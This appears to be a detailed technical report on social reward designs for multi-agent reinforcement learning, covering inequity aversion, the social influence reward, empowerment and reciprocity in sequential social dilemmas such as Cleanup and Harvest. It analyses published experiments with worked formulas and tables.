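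The experiment has some weaknesses as evidence for this reading. Delaying a penalty also shrinks it for a learner that discounts the future, by almost two-thirds over 100 steps at a discount factor of 0.99. Raising α or β to compensate would have shown how much of the damage came from bad timing and how much from a weaker penalty. More basically, any reward is harder to learn from when it comes late. If the agents received their apple rewards 100 steps after eating, they would struggle to learn to eat, and no one would conclude that the apple reward was only a learning aid.

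Timing can't be the whole explanation in Cleanup either. Once two other agents are cleaning, a selfish agent earns more in the orchard than by cleaning, even over a full episode, so perfect foresight would not lead it to clean. The guilt term therefore has to change which behaviour earns that agent more reward, as well as how soon the agent learns this. In Harvest, foresight would help more, since an agent with a patch to itself would gain from leaving some apples. But each agent shares the orchard with four others, who may take whatever it leaves.

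### How many cooperators guilt needs

In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues give a small mathematical model of how the two terms change short-run payoffs. They swap α and β there, but in this report β still stands for guilt.

Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, with d greater than c. Let s be the share of cooperators in a large group. The average payoff is then

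average = d − (d − c) × s.

A cooperator is never ahead of anyone, so guilt leaves its payoff at c. A defector is ahead of the average by (d − c) × s. Guilt takes β times that amount, which leaves the defector with

d − β × (d − c) × s.

Cooperation pays better when this is less than c. Moving d − c to one side gives β × (d − c) × s > d − c, and dividing by d − c leaves

β × s > 1.

Guilt sustains cooperation only if its weight times the share of cooperators is greater than 1. If d is 3, c is 1 and β is 1.5, a defector in a group where half the members cooperate gets 1.5 after guilt is subtracted, which is still more than the cooperator's 1. When 80% cooperate, the defector gets only 0.6. Defecting stops being the better choice when two-thirds of the group cooperates. This threshold would be the same if d were 300, because a larger payoff for defecting also increases the lead that the defector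 feels guilty about.

Since *s* can't exceed 1, β must be greater than 1. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out a β that high for people, and the inequity-averse players in *Social Preferences and Cooperation* also have a β below 1. The requirement is so strict because cooperators in the model get nothing back for their effort. Fehr and Schmidt's contributors get back a fraction *a* of each dollar, so *a* + β only has to exceed 1.

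The β of 0.05 used in the experiments fails this test if it goes into the formula unchanged. But smoothing strengthens its effect, so it is fairer to replace β with the discounted penalty per extra apple. With the illustrative λ of 0.975, that penalty is 1.13, and cooperation would need a share of at least 88%. With the slower fading that Wang and colleagues used, the penalty is 1.44 and the required share falls to 69%. With the λ of 0.9 in Demir and colleagues' version, no share is large enough.

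The condition agrees fairly well with one experimental result. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt resolved Cleanup only when a large proportion of the group had it, and in their discussion they speak of needing a homogeneous guilty population. The condition is about the share of agents that cooperate, while the experiment varied the share with the guilt term. But a selfish agent has no short-run reason to cooperate in this model, so the number of guilty agents limits the number of cooperators. If the effective β is not far above 1, nearly all agents have to be guilty.

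The two steady cleaners are much harder to fit. With five agents, s becomes the fraction of the other four that cooperate, since that is what matters to each agent.

| Other agents cleaning | Share of the others | Effective β needed for cleaning to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No value is enough |
| 1 | 0.25 | Above 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Above 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Above 1.33 |
| 4 | 1 | Above 1 |

Each of the two cleaners has one other agent cleaning with it, and keeps cleaning only if the effective β is above 4. Each of the three agents in the orchard sees two cleaners, and stays there only if the effective β is below 2. No value meets both conditions. In this model, more cleaners mean more guilt for those still in the orchard, so the group should move towards everyone cleaning or no one cleaning, rather than settle into a stable split.

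The model probably fails here because it treats c and d as fixed. In Cleanup, the payoff in the orchard depends on how many agents are cleaning. With no cleaners there are no apples, and past a certain point another cleaner adds very little. If one of only two cleaners leaves, it also reduces its own future supply of apples, an effect that a short-run model leaves out. The three agents in the orchard may also have kept their own guilt low by leaving enough apples for the cleaners, much as the free-riders did in Wei and colleagues' pairs. Hughes and colleagues' argument gives a good reason why guilt in one agent alone isn't enough, but it doesn't explain the division of labour they observed.

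### Why guilt and envy need different starting points

The condition also means that guilt can't start cooperation from nothing. When s is zero, a defector earns the same as everyone else and so gets no penalty. Hughes and colleagues therefore argue that guilt works only if the first things agents learn already produce several cooperators. They say this happens in Cleanup but not in Harvest. That is plausible, since Cleanup begins without apples and some agent has to clean before anyone can earn a reward, whereas in Harvest the obvious first thing to learn is to eat whatever is in reach.

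For envy, the model lowers both payoffs. A cooperator loses some reward because it is behind the average, and a defector loses some because envious cooperators fine it. Both losses grow with the gap between the average and the cooperator's payoff, which is (d − c) × (1 − s). Let p be the strength of the fines' effect on defectors and q the strength of envy's effect on cooperators. Hughes and colleagues assume that p is larger than q. The same algebra as before then gives

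(p − q) × (1 − s) > 1

as the condition for cooperation to pay. Here 1 − s is the share of defectors, so envy works best when defectors are common. If p − q is 2, cooperation pays until half the group is cooperating. Beyond that point there are too few defectors to provoke enough fining, and defection pays again. The group should settle at a mixture, where guilt would have pushed it to one extreme.

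This matches how envy took hold in Harvest, where agents first learn to defect. But the model assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It requires fines to fall mainly on defectors, whereas an envious agent responds only to who has more. Hughes and colleagues suggest two reasons why defectors might still bear most of the fines. Agents that avoid the policing agent may end up cooperating, as they do when they leave apples alone in Harvest. And policing agents have a reason not to fire at each other, because the target may retaliate. The second reason can't explain their most striking result, because only one agent in five was envious, so there were no other policing agents to retaliate. The model also assumes that cooperators in general are envious, which was not the case in that experiment.

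### Three games with buttons

In Cleanup and Harvest, an agent's distaste for inequality is hard to separate from the long-run benefits of cooperation. Hughes and colleagues also built three games without those benefits. They modelled the games on the dictator game, a standard laboratory experiment in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. A purely selfish person would give nothing, but most subjects offer between 10% and 50%.

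In each game, two agents are in separate rooms on a grid and can affect each other only by pressing a button. The episode ends when all the apples are gone.

| Game | Apples at the start | What the button does |
|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | All in the left room | The left agent sends all its uneaten apples to the right room |
| Give apples | Twice as many on the left | The left agent adds apples to the right room and keeps its own |
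| Take apples | Twice as many on the left | The right agent removes all uneaten apples from the left room |

A selfish agent gains nothing by pressing any of these buttons, and the baseline agents behaved accordingly. Agents with the guilt term pressed significantly more often in Give apples, where giving doesn't reduce their own harvest, and in Dictate apples, where pressing could only reduce it. Agents with the envy term pressed the button in Take apples, which destroyed the richer agent's food and narrowed the gap between them but gained them nothing else.

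The button in Dictate apples sends whatever is left when it is pressed, so an agent can eat some of its apples first and then give away the rest. This makes the game closer to choosing a split than it first appears. An agent that has eaten first can also shrink its lead by giving, because the other agent then starts eating. A β of 0.05 is far too small to produce gifts in a one-shot game, so it could produce them in the gridworld only with smoothing.

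These games suggest that the inequity terms do more than help agents learn. There is no river to restore or orchard to protect, so the guilty agent gets no long-run benefit from giving its apples away. It gives them away because the added term has changed what it works towards. The added term has also changed what the envious agent works towards in Take apples, where its behaviour is a clear case of spite for a gridworld. Both agents are reducing the difference between two running totals, and whether the result looks kind or cruel depends on which agent is ahead and which action is available.

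### Free-riders, luck and the choice of mix

Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are easy to exploit. They infer this from the need for every agent in the group to be guilty. If selfish agents join, they can benefit from the clean river while others do the work. Because α is zero for a guilty agent, it incurs no penalty for being behind, however far ahead the free-riders are, and so gains nothing by fining them.

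Some of the same researchers later tried an approach that does respond to free-riders. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained one selfish agent alongside four imitators. An imitator estimates each agent's "niceness", which is how much that agent's actions raise or lower another agent's future rewards. It is then penalized by the square of the difference between its own recent niceness and the selfish agent's. If the selfish agent starts to free-ride, the imitators soon do the same, and everyone harvests less, including the free-rider.

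Training a selfish agent alongside imitators produced better results for the group in both Cleanup and Harvest. When Eccles and colleagues removed the imitators and continued training, the selfish agent went back to free-riding. It had learned to cooperate only while doing so increased its own reward. A guilty agent doesn't give a selfish partner this incentive, because it reacts to how many apples others have and ignores how they got them.

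Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents judge by outcomes and don't predict what each agent is likely to earn, which is a weakness in games where chance plays a large part. An agent that happens to be standing where several apples grow receives the same penalty as one that got ahead by not cleaning the river.

Wei and colleagues tried to fix this by comparing the agents' expected future returns. In their two-player Cleanup with the unreliable beam, both agents became regular cleaners in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity aversion, and the pairs collected more than twice as much reward. These gains can't all be credited to comparing future returns, because the agents also received reward directly from their partner's success. The chosen settings gave the partner's rewards a weight of 0.7 and the agent's own only 0.3.

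The designers also have to choose how many agents get each term. Hughes and colleagues treat this mix as a setting to tune, and expect it to matter most in games whose outcomes are unequal by design. Demir and colleagues later took up that problem. Since each term helps much in only one of the two games, the designers have to know which kind of dilemma the agents will face before choosing which kind of inequity they should dislike.

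In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents different preferences, chosen by the researchers, about how rewards should be divided between themselves and others. The results suggest that agents from varied populations learn policies that perform better and work in a wider range of situations than those learned in uniform populations.

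## How the social influence reward is computed

The social influence reward that Jaques and colleagues designed is calculated only from the probabilities of the agents' actions. Unlike the inequity aversion reward, it does not depend on what the other agents earn.

Call the agent that gets the reward k and the agent it influences j. At each step the calculation runs as follows:

1. Agent k acts, and j's policy gives a probability for each action j might take in response.
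2. The program swaps in each action k could have taken instead, keeps the rest of the situation fixed, and works out what j's probabilities would then have been.
3. It averages all these sets of probabilities, including the actual one, and weights each by how likely k was to take the action behind it. The average describes how j would act without knowing what k had done.
4. It measures how far j's actual probabilities are from the average. This distance is k's influence on j.

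The rest of the situation includes j's view of the map and the contents of its network's memory. If these weren't held fixed, a coincidence could be counted as influence. For example, if an apple appears and both agents head for it, their actions match even though neither affected the other.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise:

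influence of k on j = sum over j's actions of p(aⱼ | aₖ) × ln[p(aⱼ | aₖ) / p(aⱼ)]

Here p(aⱼ | aₖ) is the probability of j's action given what k did, and p(aⱼ) is the average from the third step. Adding up k's influence on all the agents it can affect gives c, and k's reward for learning is

r = α × e + β × c

where e is the extrinsic reward. This α and β only set the balance between apples and influence, and have nothing to do with envy and guilt.

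### A worked example

Suppose k has two actions, A and B, and takes each half the time. Agent j goes left with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, and otherwise goes right. On average, then, j goes left half the time. If k takes A, its influence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193.

The influence is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Action B gives the same result by symmetry. If j ignored k, the influence would be zero. If j always went left after A and right after B, the influence would be ln 2, or about 0.693.

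The influence reward doesn't depend on why j goes left. Action A might be a step towards apples that j can't see, so that j follows k to the food, or it might turn k to aim its fining beam, so that j flees. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so k gets 0.193 either way. The formula has no term for j's welfare, and any apples or fines that j receives count only in j's own reward. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be uncooperative, and that whether it leads to cooperation may depend on the game and on the balance between the two weights.

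In a small game used to check the calculation, one agent can let another out of a box, and the influence reward spiked when it did so. An agent that could lock the other in would presumably get a similar spike for doing that, if it changed the other's next move as much.

The reward also depends on how often k takes each action, because those frequencies weight the average. The table varies how often k takes A and holds j's reactions fixed.

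| How often k takes A | j's average chance of going left | Reward for A | Reward for B | k's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.073 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0 | – | 0 |

Rare actions get the largest reward because they move j furthest from its usual behaviour. If k always takes the same action in a given situation, it gets no reward, even if j would have reacted strongly to a different one. The reward therefore gives k an incentive to vary its actions as well as to get a reaction from j.

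The value of influence relative to an apple depends on β. In the version where agents predict one another's actions, the best β values were 0.62 in Cleanup and 2.52 in Harvest. If α is 1, an influence of 0.193 is worth about an eighth of an apple in Cleanup and almost half an apple in Harvest. An agent can earn this reward at every step.

### Mutual information and empowerment

Averaged over k's actions, the influence reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the actions of k and j it is

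I = sum over both agents' actions of p(aₖ, aⱼ) × ln[p(aₖ, aⱼ) / (p(aₖ) × p(aⱼ))].

The probability of a pair of actions, p(aₖ, aⱼ), is p(aₖ) × p(aⱼ | aₖ). Substituting this cancels p(aₖ) inside the logarithm and leaves

I = sum over k's actions of p(aₖ) × (influence of that action on j).

The last column of the table therefore gives the mutual information for each of k's habits. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which agent is influencing which. Jaques and colleagues preferred to reward each action separately because this preserves the direction of influence from k to j and makes it easier for k to learn which of its actions had an effect. They also note that whether trained agents end up with high mutual information depends on the learning process.

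The equality also depends on the choice of distance. Jaques and colleagues tried several, and their best agents in the simplest version of the method didn't use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In Harvest, those agents used pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm in the formula, evaluated for the action j actually takes. In the example, k would get 0.47 if j went left after A and lose 0.92 if j went right, which still averages 0.193. In Cleanup, the best agents used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose average is not the mutual information, so they were not strictly maximising mutual information.

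Jaques and colleagues call their reward a social form of empowerment. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its own future. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) define it in *Empowerment* as the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what its sensors register afterwards. When each action has only one possible outcome, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. On an open grid, an agent that can stay put or move in four directions can reach five cells in one step, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. At the end of a corridor it can reach only two cells, which gives 1 bit.

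The words "largest possible" make empowerment a measure of what an agent could do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the maximising behaviour to score a situation, without implying that anyone will behave that way. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) use "effective empowerment" for the mutual information under an agent's actual behaviour. In the worked example, an agent that takes A 90% of the time has an effective influence of 0.073 nats, but it would have 0.193 nats if it used both actions equally.

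The social influence reward is closer to effective empowerment than to empowerment, except that it measures the agent's effect on another agent's actions instead of on its own future. An agent that maximises empowerment can stay in a state where it has many options without acting on them, while an agent that learns from the influence reward has to keep influencing the other agent to be rewarded.

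### Three ways to obtain the probabilities

The formula uses the probability that j would have taken each action if k had acted differently, which k can't observe. Jaques and colleagues got these probabilities in three ways.

In the basic version, the program reads agent j's action probabilities directly from j's policy network, which requires centralized training. Agent j also has to see k's action before choosing its own. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that if two agents choose at the same moment from separate policies, their actions are independent once the state is fixed, so the mutual information between them is always zero. The paper's method gives all the agents a shared random signal, which correlates their actions without any agent's action affecting another's.

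Jaques and colleagues instead divided the five agents into influencers, which acted first, and agents that could only be influenced. They tried one to four influencers, which could not influence one another. An influencer could earn the reward even for affecting an agent it could not see. In some runs, the other agents also received the influence reward.

The second version adds a message channel. At every step, each agent sends one symbol from a small set, and every agent receives all the symbols on the next step. The formula stays the same, except that k's previous message replaces its action. Because messages arrive one step before the actions they may affect, any agent can influence any other. Computing the reward still requires access to the listener's policy.

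When agents can send messages, each has one policy for moving around and another for messages, and only the message policy learns from the influence reward. Jaques and colleagues argue that this removes the problem of harmful influence. A listener can ignore messages, and because its movement policy trains only on its own extrinsic reward, it should learn to respond only to messages that help it earn more. A speaker that sent misleading messages would therefore lose its influence. They say this may not hold when agents meet only once.

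The argument concerns the listener's interests, which can differ from the group's. In Harvest, a message that leads a listener to the last apple in a patch helps the listener but hurts everyone else.

In the third version, each agent contains a model of other agents, a network that learns to predict what the others will do next. Its inputs are everyone's latest actions and the agent's own view of the map, and it trains by comparing its predictions with what the others actually do. To calculate its influence, agent k runs the model once with its real action and again with each alternative. It needs to see the others' actions, but not their policies or rewards. Since the predictions are for the following step, all five agents can influence one another.

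Errors in k's model cause errors in its reward. If the model wrongly predicts that j will react, k is rewarded for influence it doesn't have, at least until further training corrects the model. Predictions are worse for agents out of sight, so k is rewarded only for influencing agents it can see. Jaques and colleagues recognise that this could encourage agents to stay close together, but defend it by arguing that people like company too.

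This version is the most relevant to the simple-drives hypothesis, because no animal can read another's policy directly. The formula is still one line long, but it depends on a network that must first learn about other agents. An innate drive of this kind would have to rely on something the brain learns after birth.

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, object that a drive to engage with others seems to be present soon after birth and so shouldn't require sophisticated counterfactual reasoning. They simulated two agents on a circle that can sense only when they cross the other agent, its "shadow" or a fixed object. An agent receives one of their rewards both for influencing the other agent and for being influenced by it. This reward measures the mutual information between what the agent does and what it then senses, and between what it senses and what it then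 does. It is calculated from the agent's recent history alone, without imagining alternatives.

### Giving influence a direction

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, criticise the social influence reward because its Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much another agent's behaviour changes, but not in what way. They conclude that the reward is of limited use as an incentive to cooperate.

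Strong coordination can be a problem even when agents share all their rewards. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rescue game in which two agents earn 11 if both go to target A and 7 if both go to target B, and lose 30 if one goes to each. Going to B together takes as much coordination as going to A together, so a reward for correlated behaviour can keep the pair at B. To avoid this, PMIC increases mutual information in episodes that went well and decreases it in episodes that went badly.

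*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar correction at each step, multiplying the size of an agent's effect on its teammates by a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the team's prospects have improved. It also follows the effect over several steps. This would matter in Cleanup, where removing waste may change nobody's next move but bring other agents to new apples much later. The social influence reward largely misses such delayed effects. But both corrections rely on a reward shared by the whole team, which Cleanup and Harvest don't have.

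#### Reciprocators

Zhou and colleagues designed agents called Reciprocators for players with separate interests. Their starting point is value influence, the amount by which one agent's action raises or lowers another's expected return:

value influence of i on j = (j's expected return after i's action) − (j's expected return averaged over the actions i might have taken)

Leading j to food now gives a positive number, and threatening j gives a negative one. Jaques and colleagues had suggested something similar as future work. They thought agents could develop a form of "empathy" by simulating how their actions affect another agent's expected reward.

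A Reciprocator doesn't simply get paid for helping, however. It keeps a running balance with each partner, adding the partner's value influence on it and subtracting its own value influence on the partner. Its intrinsic reward at each step is

previous balance × its current value influence on the partner.

Suppose a partner's actions have raised a Reciprocator's expected return by 2, so the balance is 2. If the Reciprocator then raises the partner's expected return by 0.5, it gets a reward of 1, and the balance falls to 1.5 if the partner has no further effect on it. If the Reciprocator lowers the partner's return by 0.5, it gets a reward of −1. If the partner had lowered the Reciprocator's expected return by 2, the signs would be reversed, and the Reciprocator would be rewarded for hurting the partner. When the balance is zero, the reward is zero whether the Reciprocator helps or hurts the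 partner.

A Reciprocator is meant to teach its partner that cooperation brings more reward. The imitators that Eccles and colleagues trained did this by matching a selfish agent's niceness. Zhou and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. Two selfish learners averaged −1.98 each, while a selfish learner and a Reciprocator averaged −1.06 and −1.03.

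The experiments also included a game called Coins, in which picking up any coin earns a reward of 1, but taking the other player's coin reduces that player's reward by 2. Selfish learners paired with Reciprocators learned to favour their own coins, and so did two Reciprocators playing each other.

This direction requires more information than any version of the social influence reward, because Zhou and colleagues assume that every agent sees the full state of the game and everyone's actions and rewards. Like the social influence reward, value influence does not register habitual behavior. If a partner always cooperates, its action is no better than its average action, so its value influence falls to zero and the Reciprocator stops giving it credit. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why a Reciprocator's rate of cooperation rose and fell in one of their experiments. As its partner became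 predictable, the Reciprocator went back to exploiting it, until the balance changed and cooperation became rewarding again.

#### Choosing whose options to enlarge

Influence can also be given a direction by rewarding an agent for increasing its own or another agent's empowerment. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) calculate empowerment as an agent's control over its own future state, and treat other agents' actions as noise that interferes with that control. An "egoistic" agent chooses the action that most increases its own empowerment. An "altruistic" agent does the same for another agent chosen by the designer. The agents compute their actions from a simplified model of the physics, without trial-and-error learning.

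In one simulation, an elastic tendon linked the tips of two motorised pendulums. When both were egoistic and one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright. Making one altruistic let the other reach the top with motors too weak to get it there when both were egoistic.

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 100 in which one member led and the rest served it. The leader's empowerment rose, and it flew against the rest of the flock. The others lined up with one another and gave up their freedom to choose a direction.

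Enlarging another agent's options requires some knowledge of that agent. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) points out that calculating another agent's empowerment requires knowing which actions it can take and having a simulator of the environment. It proposes instead estimating how much choice the other agent has among future states, which an agent can do by watching what happens.

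Choosing to help one person can also harm those left out. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase one user's effective empowerment in small gridworlds that also contained a bystander. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted randomly. In one case the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

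In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new reward increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

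## What influence-seeking agents learned to do

*Intrinsic Social Motivation via Causal Influence in Multi-Agent RL* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of their influence study, reports three experiments on the reward. One tested the basic reward, one tested the message channel, and one tested the model of other agents. All the groups had five agents and played Cleanup or Harvest.

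Each experiment compared the influence-seeking agents with two other groups, baseline agents and ablated agents. The ablated agents had the same networks as the influence-seeking agents but no influence reward, so any benefit from the extra components would appear in this group too. In the first experiment, the ablated agents could see the influencers' actions before choosing their own. In the second, they could send messages but learned what to send only from the extrinsic reward. In the third, they learned to predict one another.

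For every type of agent, Jaques and colleagues searched at random for good training settings and ran the best settings with five random seeds. Training lasted 300 million steps, or 500 million in the third experiment, where the models of other agents needed time to learn. In all three experiments and both games, the influence-seeking agents ended with a higher collective return than either comparison group.

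### Scores in the two games

Jaques and colleagues listed the final collective returns next to the scores that Hughes and colleagues had reached with inequity aversion.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

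No single version of the influence reward beats inequity aversion in both games. The basic version is 43% ahead in Harvest and the message version 27% ahead, but both score well below it in Cleanup. The version with a model of other agents is 43% ahead in Cleanup and 22% behind in Harvest. A designer would have to switch versions between games to beat inequity aversion in both. The inequity aversion scores presumably also come from different versions, guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest, since each term had little effect in the other game.

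The Harvest scores also include points lost to fines, and these losses are large when envious agents do the policing. The basic influence version scores 323 points higher than inequity aversion, which is about what six fines per episode would take away. Its agents may have looked after the orchard better, or they may have fined one another less.

Both prediction and the influence reward contributed to the score of 392 in Cleanup. Jaques and colleagues found that the ablated agents also did well in Cleanup, and suggest that learning to predict others helped them cooperate. A network that predicts its neighbours' next moves must track what they are doing, and its policy can use the same information. After tuning, the weight on the prediction task was also about eleven times as high in the influence-seeking agents as in the ablated ones, so the two groups differed in more than the reward.

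Other design choices also affected the scores. In the basic experiment, the best setting for Cleanup had only one influencer, and the other four agents received the influence reward for being influenced. The score of 190 comes from a group in which every agent had some incentive to make the influence work. The best setting for Harvest had three influencers and didn't reward agents for being influenced. Jaques and colleagues dropped this extra reward in the other two experiments because it rules out training agents independently.

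The Harvest scores leave out the runs in which an agent never learned to eat, so the table does not show whether influence-seeking groups and baseline groups failed in this way at different rates.

Influence-seeking agents also had more settings to tune, such as the weight on influence and the measure of distance, and so more chances of finding a lucky combination. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the advantage remained when Jaques and colleagues compared the five best settings for each type of agent, and when they multiplied collective return by equality.

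### Influence or distraction

Collective return can rise even if an added reward only distracts an agent from eating. A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, illustrated this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between Alice and Bob. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If Alice is offered an extra $5 per round for always cooperating, she accepts, and Bob does best to defect every time. Collective return would exclude the bonus, so it rises from $2 per round, when both defected, to $3. Bob gets all $3 and has not learned to cooperate.

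The commenter worried that influence-seeking agents might exploit the commons less because they are busy finding and passing on useful information. This could well happen in Harvest. An agent that spends part of its time on influence picks fewer apples, so the orchard recovers faster, much as it did when one agent never learned to eat.

Multiplying the collective return by equality wouldn't necessarily expose the problem. If four agents earned 250 each and a distracted fifth earned 50, the group would have a collective return of 1,050 and an equality score of 0.85, for a combined score of about 890. The baseline group couldn't score above 485 even with perfect equality.

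Distraction is a weaker explanation for Cleanup, where apple growth depends on how clean the river is and leaving apples unpicked doesn't help more grow. An agent that eats less mostly leaves more for the other agents. For the group's total to double, someone has to clean more or the agents have to collect the apples sooner. In Harvest, one could measure the effect of distraction directly by rewarding some agents for a pointless activity, such as turning in circles, and checking how much the collective return rises.

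Influence might also help by making learning less noisy. *PIMAEX* (2025), a later proposal for influence-based rewards, repeats a point from Jaques and colleagues that social influence reduces the variance of the policy gradient, the estimate an agent uses to adjust its policy. This estimate varies a lot from one sample to the next, and more so in larger groups, because an agent's reward also depends on what all the others do. Lower variance, like the immediate penalties from inequity aversion, could make cooperation easier to learn without giving an agent any stake in how the others fare.

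### An agent that moved only for apples

To see how influence was helping, Jaques and colleagues studied recordings of high-scoring groups. In one Cleanup episode, a single agent had been trained as an influencer. The other agents wandered around while they waited for apples to appear. The influencer used only two movement actions. It stepped right when there was an apple to pursue and turned left on the spot the rest of the time.

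At step 49, the influencer stepped right towards an apple outside a second agent's view. This shifted the second agent's action probabilities, which gave the influencer a large influence reward. At another point, a third agent had been cleaning the river and could not see whether any apples had grown. The influencer kept turning left, which signalled that none had. Jaques and colleagues compare this signalling to the waggle dance of honeybees, and they saw similar behaviour in Harvest.

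The influence reward helps explain why the agent gave up wandering. Suppose that 10% of the time there is an apple that only the influencer can see. If the influencer steps right on 90% of those occasions and on 25% of the others, the chance of an apple when it steps right is only 29%. If it steps right only when there is an apple, the chance is 100%. The second agent then has a much better reason to react, and a stronger reaction brings the influencer more reward. The reward probably encouraged this predictability, even though its formula has no term for it.

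The influencer's help looks more like a by-product. The influencer was going to eat the apple itself, whereas an agent that wanted the second agent to eat could have left the apple alone. It would also have received the same influence reward if the second agent had arrived too late to find anything.

The influence-seeking agent seems to have done no cleaning in this episode, since it spent its time pursuing apples or turning on the spot. That makes it a free-rider in this game, but it was still useful, because a cleaner that can tell whether apples have appeared doesn't need to keep leaving the river to check.

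The other agents may have had another reason to respond to the influencer. If this group used the best Cleanup settings, part of their reward came from letting the influencer affect them, so they might have reacted to its moves even when doing so brought them few extra apples.

An agent could also gain influence by threatening others with its fining beam. Jaques and colleagues believe this didn't happen because sharing information takes less sacrifice and works better. Their settings for Cleanup support this. Their best basic agents there measured influence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. With a weight of 0.146, influence over one agent therefore adds at most about 0.1 to the reward per step. An agent loses 1 when it hits another with the beam, about as much as it could gain from ten steps of maximum influence over the target. If threats needed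 an occasional hit to stay credible, they would use up much of the reward they brought in, but they might be worthwhile in a game with a smaller penalty for using the beam or a higher weight on influence.

### Messages that listeners can ignore

In the second experiment, the agents' messages carried no penalty and had no direct effect on the game, which economists call cheap talk. Earlier researchers had found that selfish agents failed to learn to use such channels well, and the ablated agents barely coordinated through theirs.

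With the influence reward, agents coordinated through messages at some moments, and their groups earned more. In the best setting for Cleanup, the message policy gave zero weight to the extrinsic reward from apples, so it learned what to send entirely from its effect on listeners. The best setting for Harvest kept the extrinsic reward and gave influence a weight of about 4.8.

A reward for being listened to produced messages that seem to have been useful to listeners. This is surprising at first, but it fits the argument by Jaques and colleagues that listeners can ignore messages, so they will heed only those that help them get more reward.

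#### Did listening pay?

If this argument is right, agents that listen more should earn more. Jaques and colleagues sampled 100 combinations of settings and random seeds in both games, and compared how much each agent was influenced with how much extrinsic reward it earned. They normalised both figures within each group of five, so that a generally successful group could not create the correlation by itself. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Squared, these figures suggest that differences in influence account for roughly 45% of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12% in Harvest.

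The correlations fit the argument, but they don't show that listening caused the higher earnings. An agent that has learned the game well may both earn more and respond more sharply to everything it observes, including messages. Position could also contribute to the correlation in Cleanup, since an agent near the orchard can eat more apples than one at the river and has more use for news about them. The higher group returns are some further evidence that the messages helped, because the ablated agents had the same channel. A more direct test would be to scramble the messages to one trained listener and measure the change in its harvest.

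#### The problem of lying

A speaker might still try to mislead a listener, for example by sending it away from apples the speaker wants to eat. Jaques and colleagues rely on repeated interaction to guard against this.

Repetition limits lying, but it needn't eliminate it. Suppose that acting on a true message gains the listener one apple, and acting on a false one wastes a walk worth 0.2 of an apple. If a share q of the messages is true, listening pays as long as

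q × 1 > (1 − q) × 0.2,

which means that q has to be above one-sixth. A listener that couldn't distinguish true messages from false ones would do better to act on all of them, even if four out of five were false. The argument therefore guarantees at most that messages are useful on average.

Whether a speaker can gain from sending false messages depends on its own reward. In the best Cleanup setting, the message policy was not rewarded for collecting apples, so it had no direct incentive to mislead a rival. In Harvest, it also learned from the speaker's extrinsic reward, and a false message could get the speaker an apple that the listener would otherwise have collected. The correlation was weaker in Harvest, as one would expect if some messages there were less helpful, but the games differ in so many other ways that this is poor evidence of lying.

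The protection also depends on whether the agents are still learning. During training, a listener can gradually stop reacting to an unreliable speaker. After training, its policy is fixed, and it can respond to a new lie only if it has already learned to use its memory to track who is reliable. An agent that met an unfamiliar speaker after training would be in much the same position as in a single encounter.

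#### Measuring whether messages matter

Jaques and colleagues measured the messages in two ways. Speaker consistency is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an agent's symbols match its own actions. An agent that sends the same symbol whenever it cleans, for example, scores high. Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one agent's symbol or action and another agent's next action. Agents with the influence reward spoke more consistently, but their coordination was notably high only at the steps where influence was high. An agent's influence was above its own average on fewer than 10% of steps.

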